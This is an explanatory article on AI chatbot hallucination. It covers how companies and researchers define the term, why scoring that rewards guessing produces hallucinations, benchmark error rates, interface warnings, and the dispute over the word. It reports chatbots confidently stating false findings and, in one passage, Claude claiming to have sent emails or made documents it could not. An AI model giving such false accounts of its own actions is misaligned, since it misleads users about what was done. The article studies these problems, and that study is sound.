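# How AI Hallucination Is Defined and Explained to the People Who Use Chatbots

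## What a hallucination is and where an interface can speak about it

In generative AI, a hallucination is an output that seems plausible but is false or unsupported. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which write text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Even the best of them still hallucinate at times. Most users are not experts in AI, and many know little about the subject they asked about. Designers, companies and public authorities therefore have to explain in plain words what can go wrong and put something on the screen that helps users deal with it.

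Illingworth (2026) describes such an error from the user's side in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*. In April 2026 Illingworth asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to summarise a research paper that Illingworth had written with one co-author. According to the summary, the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper describes poetry workshops with community groups in Manchester and Bristol, whose members wrote about environmental change. It contains no memory test and no such percentage. The summary also gave the wrong year of publication.

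Nothing on the screen showed that the summary was wrong. The prose was good, the tone was that of an abstract, and the figure was exact, which, as Illingworth remarks, makes a sentence feel checked. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of the experimental literature, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) note that right and wrong answers can both be fluent, confident and coherent, so a reader who judges only by how an answer sounds has little to go on. They also cite evidence that people in cooperative conversation seldom question whether a statement is true unless something prompts them. They consider it an open question whether this habit carries over to chatbots that organisations offer to their customers.

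Published definitions of hallucination differ, mainly on whether the error must also be confident, and the choice of definition affects design. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) counts only confident errors. Under that definition, a well-placed "probably" remedies a hallucination, because the reader can then recognise the claim as a guess. If every plausible falsehood counts, the claim is still a hallucination even with "probably" added.

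### Why language models produce such errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation of hallucination, which covers both how a model learns and how its makers test it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) restates the explanation without the mathematics.

A model first learns by predicting the next word across a huge body of text. Nobody has labelled the statements in that text as true or false, so the model sees only examples of fluent language. Large models rarely make mistakes in spelling or matching brackets, because these follow regular patterns. But some facts follow no pattern. OpenAI compares learning them to predicting a pet's birthday from its photograph, which no amount of training would make possible because the dates are in effect random. A little-known person's birthday is just as unpredictable, but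 the model has learned what a birthday looks like in a sentence and can fill the gap with a date of the right form. When the researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a member of their team, it gave three different dates, all wrong. It also gave three wrong titles for Kalai's dissertation.

Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" in such cases, but the usual scoring discourages this. Most tests report only the percentage of right answers, so a guessed birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses scores higher than one that doesn't.

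Penalizing wrong answers changes when guessing improves a model's score. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and an abstention (declining to give a specific answer) scores zero. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so it beats abstaining only if p is above one half. OpenAI recommends scoring of this type, penalizing confident errors more than admitted uncertainty, and wants it used on the main leaderboards rather than only in a few extra tests.

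A 2025 comparison shows how much the scoring rule leaves out. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, and OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* sorts the answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. OpenAI compared two of its smaller models, o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, which it lists as o4-mini's successor. The last two rows below can be calculated from the first three.

| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
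|---|---|---|
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right minus wrong | −4 | −51 |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 54% | 76% |

The older model scores two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy, but 47 points lower when errors are penalized, because the newer model mostly stopped guessing and abstained instead. When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, though, it was wrong more often than right, so users could not safely take its willingness to answer as a sign of knowledge.

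Models trained to abstain whenever they are unsure would withhold many right answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has well-calibrated confidence scores, meaning that the scores match the share of right answers on average. Reducing its errors to 5% required discarding 52% of its right answers, because right and wrong answers often had similar scores. Researchers rate how well such scores separate right answers from wrong ones on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The simulated model was at 0.71, and published results for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. Even at 0.85, the model would lose about 28% of its right answers. These losses are simulated, not measured in a product, but they help explain why developers have been reluctant to let their models decline more often.

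Longer reasoning before the answer does not reliably solve the problem either. In its early SimpleQA results, OpenAI found that o1-mini and o1-preview, which reason before they answer, attempted fewer questions than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o, and suggested that reasoning might help them identify questions they could not answer. But o4-mini, which also reasons first, attempted nearly every question. Yona and colleagues cite several later studies in which extended reasoning produced more hallucinations and fewer abstentions.

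### How often current models err

The answer depends heavily on the questions and on what the errors are divided by. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering, adds points for right answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and gives zero for abstentions. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the first version in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, which means they were right barely more often than wrong on these difficult questions. By December 2026 the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 67, with 79% of its answers right, which implies that about 12% were wrong. The real improvement is probably larger than the rise in scores, because the October 2026 revision removed questions that had become too easy.

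The same benchmark also has a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis defines it as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. The published figures for Claude Fable 5.2 imply a rate of about 57%, because it answered 12% of questions wrongly out of the 21% it did not answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%, which means that when it failed to give the right answer, it seldom gave a wrong one instead. It does not mean that 4% of all its answers were wrong. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, comes third with 8%. That fits OpenAI's remark that a small model can find it easier to know its limits, since one that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori.

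A newer model is not always safer for a reader who believes everything it says. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor on closed-book questions, which the model must answer from memory. It therefore gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower than its predecessor's, but the difference was within the margin of error.

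Results for everyday use are scarcer. In 2025 OpenAI checked its models on real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, compared with 12.9% for the older GPT-4o. Users read whole responses, though, and 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses contained at least one major error, compared with 20.6% of GPT-4o's. A gpt-5-thinking response contained about seven correct claims, so if errors were independent, nearly 30% of its responses would contain at least one. The published 4.8% is far lower partly because it excludes minor errors, and errors may also cluster in a few responses. In December 2025 OpenAI explained that another language model with web access does the checking, so the rates also depend on that model's judgement.

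OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on a different sample, conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors on them than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that error rates on such hard cases should be much higher than in ordinary use, so users can learn from the comparison that the newer model errs less, but not how often it errs. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation outside the industry, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims then circulating online. It does not give an error rate either, but it found that several models gave misinformation, both before and after it had published its own articles on those claims.

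A user's own experience is also a weak guide. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam above them. The prompts come in 136 families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Their average fell to 85.8% when success required getting all four variants right on four attempts each, or sixteen correct answers.

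This is not a hallucination rate, because errors in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers and the researchers had kept only prompts that at least one model had already failed. The pattern of the failures is still relevant. In most families where a stronger model failed at all, it had trouble with exactly one prompt and solved the other three every time. Someone who gets a good answer to one question has therefore learned rather little about how the chatbot will answer a slightly different one. Asking the same question again is only a partial defence, because about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six recorded attempts.

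Kelly and colleagues also checked whether the wrong answers expressed any doubt. Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives in 39% of the failed cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The researchers did not label the right answers in the same way, so the figures cannot show whether hedging was a useful signal, since a model that hedged on every answer would also score well.

### Where a company can tell users about error

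Blanchard and colleagues separate measures that reduce the number of errors before anyone sees them from measures that change what users do with the errors that remain. The second group is the business of the interface. A company has roughly six places to work with, here in the order in which a user meets them:

- Terms of service and sign-up pages, where the company can state once, before the first question, that the system can be wrong.
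- The standing notice on the chat page, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". This is a general warning, since it does not indicate where the mistakes are. A targeted warning appears with a kind of question, or a particular answer, where errors are likelier.
- The wording of the answer, which can include "I'm not sure" or an outright abstention.
- Marks on the answer, for instance a highlight on doubtful words or a label that reads "low confidence".
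- Sources beside the answer, as links or quoted passages, so that the reader can check it.
- Correction afterwards, through a button for reporting an error or a message that an earlier answer was wrong.

Designers use the term "factuality indicator" for any interface element meant to help a reader judge whether an answer is true, such as a confidence label or a list of sources. Stated confidence is the system's own indication, in words, labels or numbers, of how likely its answer is to be correct.

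Terms and standing notices are easy to provide because they require no knowledge of the particular answer, but for the same reason they look the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Hedged wording and highlights need a signal about the particular answer, and the 0.70 to 0.85 range above limits how good that signal can be. Sources leave the judgement to the reader but make it easier. Correction comes too late for the reader's first decision, though it may help other people. The GPT-6 Astra test used conversations in which users had flagged errors, and OpenAI reports that the new model is significantly less likely to repeat those errors.

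The company also speaks to its users through advertising. Blanchard and colleagues point out that an organisation that promotes its tool as reliable or already vetted can suppress the doubt its disclaimer should raise.

### Trust, scepticism, verification and reliance

Researchers can judge whether a notice works only if they know what it is supposed to change. Trust is a user's attitude towards the system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish three other outcomes that studies often conflate. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or needs checking. Verification is checking the answer against another source, whether or not the check finds the error. Reliance is whether the answer changes what the user decides or does.

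Each can occur without the others. A user may suspect an answer but act on it anyway because they lack the time to check it, or may reject it without having found anything wrong. Verification can also fail. Someone who didn't know the poetry paper and looked it up would have found a real article in a real journal, and might well have stopped there without discovering that it has nothing to do with memory. Scepticism can start from something odd in the response, or from knowing that some kinds of answer, such as citations, are more error-prone. Nothing in the poetry summary would have seemed odd to someone who had not read the paper.

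Overreliance is accepting wrong answers, underreliance is rejecting right ones, and appropriate reliance is accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. An experiment that reports only overreliance can make a harmful warning look successful, because it leaves out the right answers that users reject. In an invented example, a user sees 100 answers, 90 right and 10 wrong, first without a warning and then with one.

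| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 88 | 80 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 | 10 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 | 7 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 2 | 3 |
| Overreliance (share of the 10 wrong answers accepted) | 80% | 70% |
| Underreliance (share of the 90 right answers rejected) | 2% | 11% |
| Bad decisions in total | 10 | 17 |

Overreliance falls from 80% to 70%, but bad decisions rise from 10 to 17, because the warning leads the user to reject nine more answers, eight of which are right. Rejecting nine of the 96 previously accepted answers at random would catch 0.75 wrong ones on average, and the warned user catches one. The warning makes the user more sceptical but hardly better at telling good answers from bad. A cue that led the user to reject only three more answers, two wrong and one right, would cut bad decisions to nine.

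The total treats both kinds of bad decision as equally harmful, which they often aren't. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer does c times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The harm is then 8c + 2 without the warning and 7c + 10 with it, so the warning reduces harm only if c is above 8. That is easy to believe for a question about a drug dose, but not for a film recommendation.

The example also treats rejection as final, whereas a sceptical user could check the answers and recover the correct ones. Illingworth estimates that checking an original source takes about two minutes. Checking 100 answers would take 200 minutes, or 20 minutes for each of the ten errors, even if every check succeeds. If there were only two errors, it would take 100 minutes for each. As the system becomes more accurate, checking every answer becomes less worthwhile, and users have a greater need for some indication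 of which answers to check.

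## How design guides, companies and authorities define hallucination

Published definitions of hallucination differ on more than confidence. Most require the output to be false, some also require it to seem plausible, and a few depend instead on whether a source supports it.

Nielsen Norman Group, a user-experience design consultancy, defines a hallucination as output that "seems plausible but is incorrect or nonsensical" in *What Are AI Hallucinations?*, a guide for designers from December 2024 or later. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* doesn't require plausibility and covers any response that is "not factually accurate". Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?* uses the phrase "incorrect or misleading", so a misleading answer could count even if every sentence in it were true. When Italy's competition and consumer authority investigated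 the chatbot company DeepSeek in 2025, it similarly defined hallucinations as outputs that contain inaccurate, misleading or invented information.

Google Cloud's *What are AI hallucinations?* has the widest definition, "incorrect or misleading results that AI models generate". Its examples include a fraud detector that flags an honest payment and a medical system that misses a tumour. Neither system needs to generate text, and engineers already call these errors false positives and false negatives. IBM's *What are AI hallucinations?* also includes an image classifier that mistakes cats on dark blankets for dogs. If hallucination means any error by any AI system, users can no longer learn from the word what is special about chatbots, which is that their errors read like good answers.

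Other definitions require that the false content be stated confidently. In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, *Blender Bot 2.0*, from Facebook AI Research (part of what is now Meta), described models that hallucinate as ones that "confidently state information that isn't correct". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers the word "confabulation". Its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines this as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. NIST then extends the term to output that departs from the prompt or contradicts the system's earlier output, without mentioning confidence again.

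OpenAI's researchers do not define hallucination consistently either. In the abstract of their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues describe "plausible yet incorrect statements instead of admitting uncertainty". In the accompanying article, they first define hallucinations by confidence and a few lines later by plausibility. For the SimpleQA results, they equate the hallucination rate with the error rate, so a hesitant wrong answer counts as much as a confident one.

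Microsoft's main definition appears in Ho's *Why AI sometimes gets it wrong*, a company article from June 2024. It says hallucinations are technically "ungrounded" content, which means that the model has changed the data it received or added to it. The definition does not mention truth. On a page of tips for customers, however, Microsoft explains that models "perceive patterns in an AI prompt that don't exist". This is a theory of the cause, and a reader cannot use it to judge an answer. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a page for software developers, covers text that is "factually incorrect or inconsistent with the given context". The company's help page for ordinary users covers less. This difference makes sense because developers often give the model documents and can compare the output with them, while someone who types a question into a chatbot usually supplies no documents and wants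 to know whether the answer is true.

| Definition | Wording | Must it seem plausible? | Must it be confident? | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen Norman Group | "seems plausible but is incorrect or nonsensical" | Yes | No | False or nonsensical |
| OpenAI, help page | "not factually accurate" | No | No | False |
| Kalai and colleagues, paper | "plausible yet incorrect statements instead of admitting uncertainty" | Yes | Yes, in effect | False |
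| Kalai and colleagues, article, first version | "confidently generates an answer that isn't true" | No | Yes | False |
| Kalai and colleagues, article, second version | "plausible but false statements" | Yes | No | False |
| Yona and colleagues | "incorrect information delivered without appropriate qualification" | No | Yes | False |
| Anthropic, help page | "incorrect or misleading" | No | No | False or misleading |
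| Anthropic, developer page | "factually incorrect or inconsistent with the given context" | No | No | False or unsupported |
| Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* | "present inaccurate information as factual" | No | Yes | False |
| Google Cloud | "incorrect or misleading results" | No | No | False or misleading |
| Ho, for Microsoft | "ungrounded" content | No | No | Unsupported |
| Facebook AI Research | "confidently state information that isn't correct" | No | Yes | False |
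| NIST, short version | "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" | No | Yes | False |
| Italy's consumer authority | inaccurate, misleading or invented information | No | No | False, misleading or invented |

Few of these definitions make clear what "confident" means. The false summary of the poetry paper flatly stated an exact figure, without words like "certainly" or "without doubt". Yona and colleagues are clearer than most, because any error without an appropriate qualification counts, however mild its tone. Softer wording alone also would not fix a problem that NIST points out, which is that a model may support an answer with invented reasoning or citations, and these can make people trust it more.

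### Factuality and faithfulness

Researchers separate two standards that the public definitions tend to mix. Factuality is agreement with the world, and faithfulness is agreement with the source the system was given. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, imagines an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary stating that the agency rejected the vaccine would be unfaithful and false. If the summary correctly added that Merck makes the vaccine, but the article did not mention Merck, the addition would be unfaithful but true. If the article had wrongly reported a rejection, a summary that repeated the mistake would be faithful but false.

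Many researchers call a contradiction of the source an intrinsic hallucination. They agree less about its counterpart, the extrinsic hallucination. Several of the papers that Maleki and colleagues collected for the survey below define it as content that the source neither supports nor contradicts, which makes the Merck sentence a hallucination. Cossio describes it as content inconsistent with the training data or reality, and the sentence is not a hallucination by that definition.

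For *AI Hallucinations*, Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024) searched 14 databases for work from January 2013 to October 2023. They went through 3,753 records and found 333 that defined the term or took a definition from another paper. They found no consistent definition and little agreement on what characterises a hallucination. Even within machine translation, one paper defined hallucination as "fluent but irrelevant" output and another as "abnormal and unrelated" output. They narrowed some very large sets of search results before reading, so they may have missed definitions. They also used ChatGPT 3.5 to summarise the definitions in each field, so the list of definitions in their appendix is better evidence than the summaries.

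The list also shows where the two standards came from. Of its 18 definitions from 2017 to 2020, 16 compare the output with an input or a reference text. Most of that work concerned systems that translated, summarised or described something, so there was always a text to compare. Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions outside computer science before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Papers on academic work and health then grew to just over half of the 333. Their writers were mostly worried about factual errors and often had no source text to check the output against.

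Whether hallucinations are avoidable also depends partly on the definition. Cossio sets out a formal one from an earlier paper, *Hallucination is Inevitable*. Let f(s) be the only correct output for an input s. A model hallucinates if, however long its training, there is at least one input on which its output differs from f(s). The proof numbers all the models and all the inputs, then chooses f so that the correct output for each input differs from the output of the model with the same number. Every model on the list is therefore wrong on at least one input.

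Kalai and colleagues call it a misconception that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. This is compatible with the formal proof of inevitability, because the two define hallucination differently. In the proof, "I don't know" is a wrong output unless it happens to be the correct one, while Kalai and colleagues count only false statements as hallucinations, and an abstention makes none. Their definition is closer to what users care about, since an abstention may be useless but does not mislead them. The proof also gives no error rate. It shows that each model will get some question wrong, but not that people are likely to ask that question.

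### Seven hard cases

The definitions fall roughly into three groups, which define hallucination as false output, confident errors or unsupported output. Some of the output that users encounter is a hallucination under one definition but not under another.

| Case | False output | Confident error | Unsupported output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A satirical claim repeated from the web | Yes | Yes | No, because a web page contains it |
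| An out-of-date fact | Yes | Yes | No, if an older text contains it |
| An invented citation that happens to exist | No | No | Yes |
| A true statement missing from the summarised document | No | No | Yes |
| A wrong answer marked as doubtful | Yes | No | Depends on the source |
| An extra finger in an image | Only if distortion counts as falsity | Hard to apply | Perhaps, if it departs from the prompt |
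| Invention the user asked for | Yes, if taken literally | Outside the scope | Yes, but welcome |

Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, told people that geologists recommend eating rocks. The claim came from a 2021 article in the satirical newspaper the Onion, which a geoscience company had reposted because it found the article funny. Nielsen Norman Group suggests that the system treated the repost as a sign of authority. The group discusses the answer as a hallucination but stresses that the model had not made it up. The answer also fits the group's own definition badly, because few readers would find eating rocks plausible. In February 2025, an AI Overview cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers, which *New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025), a commentary on AI and misinformation, classes as a confident falsehood.

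Companies disagree about whether outdated answers count as hallucinations. Facebook AI Research complained that its earlier chatbot still placed the American football player Tom Brady at the New England Patriots after he had won the Super Bowl with Tampa Bay. It treated this as a memory problem and hallucination as a separate, worse problem. OpenAI also lists the knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends, separately from hallucination. Anthropic, however, gives outdated training as its first example of hallucinating. The separate label is more useful here because it helps people see that they should switch on web search for recent events.

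The invented citation is the reverse case. Suppose a model has no record of a paper on some subject, puts together a likely author and title, and by luck describes a paper that exists. The reference is accurate, and a user who looks it up will find the paper. But the model guessed, and the same method will usually produce a reference to a paper that does not exist. A definition that depends on falsity does not count the lucky guess as a hallucination, much as scoring on accuracy alone gives credit for a correctly guessed birthday. A user who checks only the reference can also miss an invented finding attached to a real paper, as in Illingworth's case.

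Images fit poorly into definitions written for text. A picture of an imaginary person with six fingers contains no factual claim or expression of confidence. Nielsen Norman Group covers such cases by adding "nonsensical" to its definition, and gives the example of a generated video in which a hand peels a banana in a physically impossible way. In computer vision, "hallucination" once had a favourable meaning. Maleki and colleagues trace this use to work from 2000, in which a system "hallucinated" extra pixels to make a blurred image more useful.

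A short story written on request is false and has no source, but it is what the user wanted. Ho still calls such output hallucination, but considers it beneficial. Yona and colleagues take a similar view, although they exclude creative work from their proposal, and NIST notes that people may want non-factual images, audio and video. In a public notice, it seems simpler to use the word only where the user wanted facts. People who have learned that hallucinations are sometimes good have less reason to act on a warning about them.

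Some errors concern the chatbot itself. Anthropic's *Claude is producing links that don’t work* uses "hallucination" for cases where Claude claims to have sent an email or made a document without having the tools to do so. Google's Gemini help page gives only one example, which is that Gemini can misdescribe how it works. Such claims count as hallucinations under every definition that depends on falsity, but a user can't check the email claim with a web search and has to look in the outbox or already know which tools the chatbot has.

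### From definition to remedy

If a hallucination is a false output, the obvious remedy is a model that produces fewer of them. Jakob Nielsen, who co-founded Nielsen Norman Group, defines the term as false information presented as true. In *AI Hallucinations on the Decline* (2025), he observes that larger models hallucinate less and calls waiting for better ones a good strategy for teams building complex products, with interface design to limit the damage in the meantime. Google Cloud recommends relevant training data, templates, clear instructions and regularisation, a mathematical penalty that discourages extreme predictions. This advice is for people who build or instruct a model. Under this type of definition, a label or link on the screen can reduce the harm hallucinations do but not their number.

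If a hallucination is unsupported output, the remedy is to provide sources and check the answer against them. Ho reports that Microsoft's engineers spent months connecting its Copilot assistant to Bing search results. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, finds relevant text and gives it to the model with the question. Microsoft also offered a tool that compares answers with their source documents, and was developing one that would rewrite unsupported passages automatically. Anthropic suggests a procedure that needs no extra software. The developer tells Claude to copy the relevant passages of a long document word for word before doing the task. Claude is also told to find a supporting quotation for each claim afterwards and delete any claim without one.

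Applied strictly, that procedure would delete the true sentence about Merck, and it would keep the advice to eat rocks if the satirical article was among the documents. Checking against the open web has the same weakness. Google's *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps* describes a button that colours statements according to what Google Search finds, using green for those that resemble something on the web. Google adds that the linked page is not necessarily the one Gemini used. A popular falsehood could easily turn green, so readers still have to judge whether the supporting text is reliable.

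If only confident errors count as hallucinations, a model can avoid hallucinating by stating its uncertainty. Yona and colleagues describe a suitably hedged error as "a hypothesis offered for consideration". Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. To avoid all errors, it would have to withhold all 100, including the 60 right ones. If it may hedge instead, it can give them all, and by this definition its hallucinations fall from 40 to none, although the same 40 answers are still wrong.

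Counting only confident errors as hallucinations changes the total more for some chatbots than for others. Nielsen Norman Group cites a test by the Columbia Journalism Review in which ChatGPT misattributed 153 of 200 quotations and showed uncertainty in only 7 of those cases, so the count would fall only from 153 to 146. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, the narrower count would exclude far more of Anthropic's failures than of OpenAI's, because Anthropic's models hedged more often. A company could therefore improve its published rate by making its model hedge more.

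Yona and colleagues try to rule this out. A model that attaches the same "60% sure" to every answer, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but readers can't use its hedge to work out which answers to doubt. They therefore ask for "faithful uncertainty", meaning that the uncertainty a model expresses should match the uncertainty it has. They count a model as uncertain if it would be likely to give a conflicting answer when asked again, which can be tested without knowing the correct answer. By this standard, even the lucky citation is a fault if the model presents it without a hedge, because another attempt would probably have produced a different paper.

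The weakness is that "I am confident" then means "I would say the same again", but most people will probably take it to mean "this is right". A model that has learned a falsehood well will repeat it every time without expressing doubt. Yona and colleagues call these cases "honest mistakes", but they still count as hallucinations, and only improving the model's knowledge removes them. The researchers therefore present stated uncertainty as supplementing work on factual accuracy, not replacing it.

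They also answer the objection that users prefer decisive answers and will mistake constant hedging for incompetence. A hedge can apply to one date or one line of code while the rest of the answer stays plain. It is less certain that models can place hedges well. Current models are usually decisive even when they would contradict themselves on a second attempt, and training them on examples of hedging may teach them a shortcut, such as hedging on every rare name. The right response also depends on the reason for the uncertainty. A model that is unsure what the question means should ask the user to clarify it instead of saying "I'm not certain."

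Companies that define hallucination differently can adopt similar remedies. Facebook AI Research defined it by confidence, but its remedy was to let the chatbot search the internet, and it reported that hallucinations fell from 9.1% to 3.0%. OpenAI defines it by factual accuracy and also recommends search, along with cited research and checking by the user. The definition does determine which remedies lower the reported number of hallucinations. For example, removing a true but unsupported sentence lowers the number only if the definition requires support.

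### Nielsen Norman Group's advice to designers

Nielsen Norman Group wrote for product teams that have to release an interface while hallucination remains unsolved. In a companion article, *AI Chatbots Discourage Error Checking*, the group holds designers responsible for helping users find and correct errors, and judges that most tools fail to do this. Because generated text already has good grammar, the editing left to users is mostly fact-checking, which they struggle with.

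The group mainly criticizes the small print under the chat box, the only place where many products warn users about errors. It considers this notice generic and easy to ignore, and suspects that it serves more to limit the company's liability than to warn anyone in good faith. It compares the notice to the labels required by California's Proposition 65, a law that makes businesses warn people about chemicals that can cause cancer or reproductive harm. Those labels appear on so many products that people stop noticing them, and the group expects a permanent chatbot notice to become "background clutter" too. It would rather products show a warning when an error is more likely. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on the comparison, and the group cites no measurement of what chatbot users do when they see a permanent notice.

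The group proposes using confidence scores to decide when to show a targeted warning. Some systems calculate these scores but use them only for internal tuning. Where none exist, the developer can instruct the model to estimate its own confidence, though the group acknowledges that such an estimate is unreliable. It gives the example of a friend who names Abraham Lincoln as the second US president and, when asked how sure they are, replies with an equally made-up "80%".

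The guide then describes five ways of showing uncertainty, with limits for each.

- **Hedged wording.** The answer can open with a phrase such as "I'm not completely sure, but". Citing research by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, the group recommends the first person over an impersonal "It's not clear". It suggests the technique for low-confidence answers, especially to vague questions or ones that depend heavily on context.
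- **Reasons for a prediction.** A system that identifies plants from photographs can show which features led to its guess and add a warning when confidence is low. Language models usually cannot report which factors produced an answer, so the technique suits other kinds of AI better.
- **Confidence ratings.** In medicine, law or security, a percentage can stand beside the output, as in "68% likely" for a possible sarcoma. The group would use this mainly when several predictions have similar probabilities, because a single figure of 75% or more may persuade users that they can simply trust the model. If the percentages are unreliable, it prefers high, medium and low.
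- **Several responses.** The system puts the same question to the model repeatedly, out of sight, and marks the points where the answers conflict. Furui Cheng and colleagues found that users took inconsistency as a strong sign of hallucination. A variant has several models answer or debate one another. Users who open the details must then compare the versions themselves, which takes effort.
- **Sources.** Links, cards or a reference list can encourage checking, and users notice how many sources support a statement and how trustworthy they are. The group likes the way the search tool Perplexity placed sources above the answer, but warns of a halo effect, in which the mere presence of references makes users less vigilant.

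The advice on ratings is somewhat inconsistent. If a model's "80%" is pure invention, then "high confidence" is too, and replacing the number with a word removes the false precision without adding any information. The labels can help only if they are related to accuracy. The studies that Yona and colleagues collected suggest that confidence signals taken from language models are related to accuracy, though imperfectly, so the group is too pessimistic about confidence estimates in general. Its caution is still sensible for a number that a model writes when asked, and a team could test the labels in its own product by comparing them with a sample of checked answers.

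Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, which Nielsen Norman Group lists among its references, offers much the same choices for showing confidence: categories, several alternative results or a percentage. It too treats percentages as risky, because many users don't understand probability well. IBM researchers' 2024 design principles for generative AI add deliberate friction, which slows users down at important decisions so that they review the output first.

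Microsoft's guidelines differ most visibly on the standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes. The second guideline is to make clear how well a system can do what it does. One of Microsoft's worked examples, *Google Gemini*, shows Gemini following this guideline with a disclaimer that it can make mistakes and an invitation to double-check its responses. Nielsen Norman Group uses a very similar line in ChatGPT as its example of a weak warning. Microsoft says only that the technique could reduce overreliance. It warns that such measures can backfire and tells designers to test them in context with the system's actual users.

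## The dispute over the word "hallucination"

Many philosophers, doctors and AI researchers object to the word "hallucination", however carefully a company defines it. They argue that a language model has no perceptions to go wrong, that its errors are not rare lapses, that the word shifts blame from the maker to the machine, and that it is the name of a symptom of illness. Most of them would replace it, usually with "confabulation", "bullshit" or plain "error". Argument can settle the objections about how language models work, but testing the predictions about how the word affects people who hear it requires data.

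### Perception

Tshilidzi Marwala objects to the word "hallucination" in United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* (2025). A person who hallucinates sees or hears something that isn't there, but a language model can't misperceive anything because it has no senses. Marwala prefers the term "prediction error".

Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, give a more detailed version. They start from George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's theory that a metaphor explains one thing by matching its parts to those of another. Pantsar and Fabry add that a metaphor can fail because the two things are too different, because nobody can match their parts, or because the thing it borrows from is unclear. They think "hallucination" fails in all these ways. Hallucinations are conscious experiences, and there is no evidence that chatbots have any. Hallucinating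 is a kind of perceiving, whereas producing a sentence is a kind of action. Researchers also disagree about what human hallucinations are, beyond a basic definition.

The demand for similarity seems too strict. One of the metaphors they use to explain the theory is the mind as a machine, which lets people say they feel "a little rusty". That metaphor works even though minds and machines are very different. The mismatch between perceiving and writing is a better objection, but its strength depends on the task. *Why “Hallucination”?* (Pearson, 2024), a history of the term, cites a 1982 report in which John Tait described the "hallucination of matches" in FRUMP, an early text-processing system that could find what it expected in a text regardless of what the text said. That is at least similar to misperceiving. The word therefore suits an unfaithful summary better than a birthday invented from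 memory, where the model had no source text to misread.

### A rare lapse

Another objection is that "hallucination" implies a malfunction. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater use the example of Macbeth's dagger in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. Macbeth's eyesight is nearly always reliable, and it fails when he sees a dagger in the air. But ChatGPT predicts likely text in the same way whether the result is true or false, so it isn't malfunctioning when it invents a court case. They propose "bullshit" instead, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for what people say when they don't care whether it is true. They apply the word to ChatGPT's correct answers too.

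The premise is correct, but it doesn't show that errors are common. The same process can produce both right and wrong answers and still produce mostly right ones, and only measurement can show the proportions. The model's confidence scores also separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent, so it does not treat the two identically. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, compares a language model to a compass, which responds only to the Earth's magnetic field but still helps people find geographic north. Similarly, the most likely next word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. How often likely words make true sentences depends on the training data and later fine-tuning.

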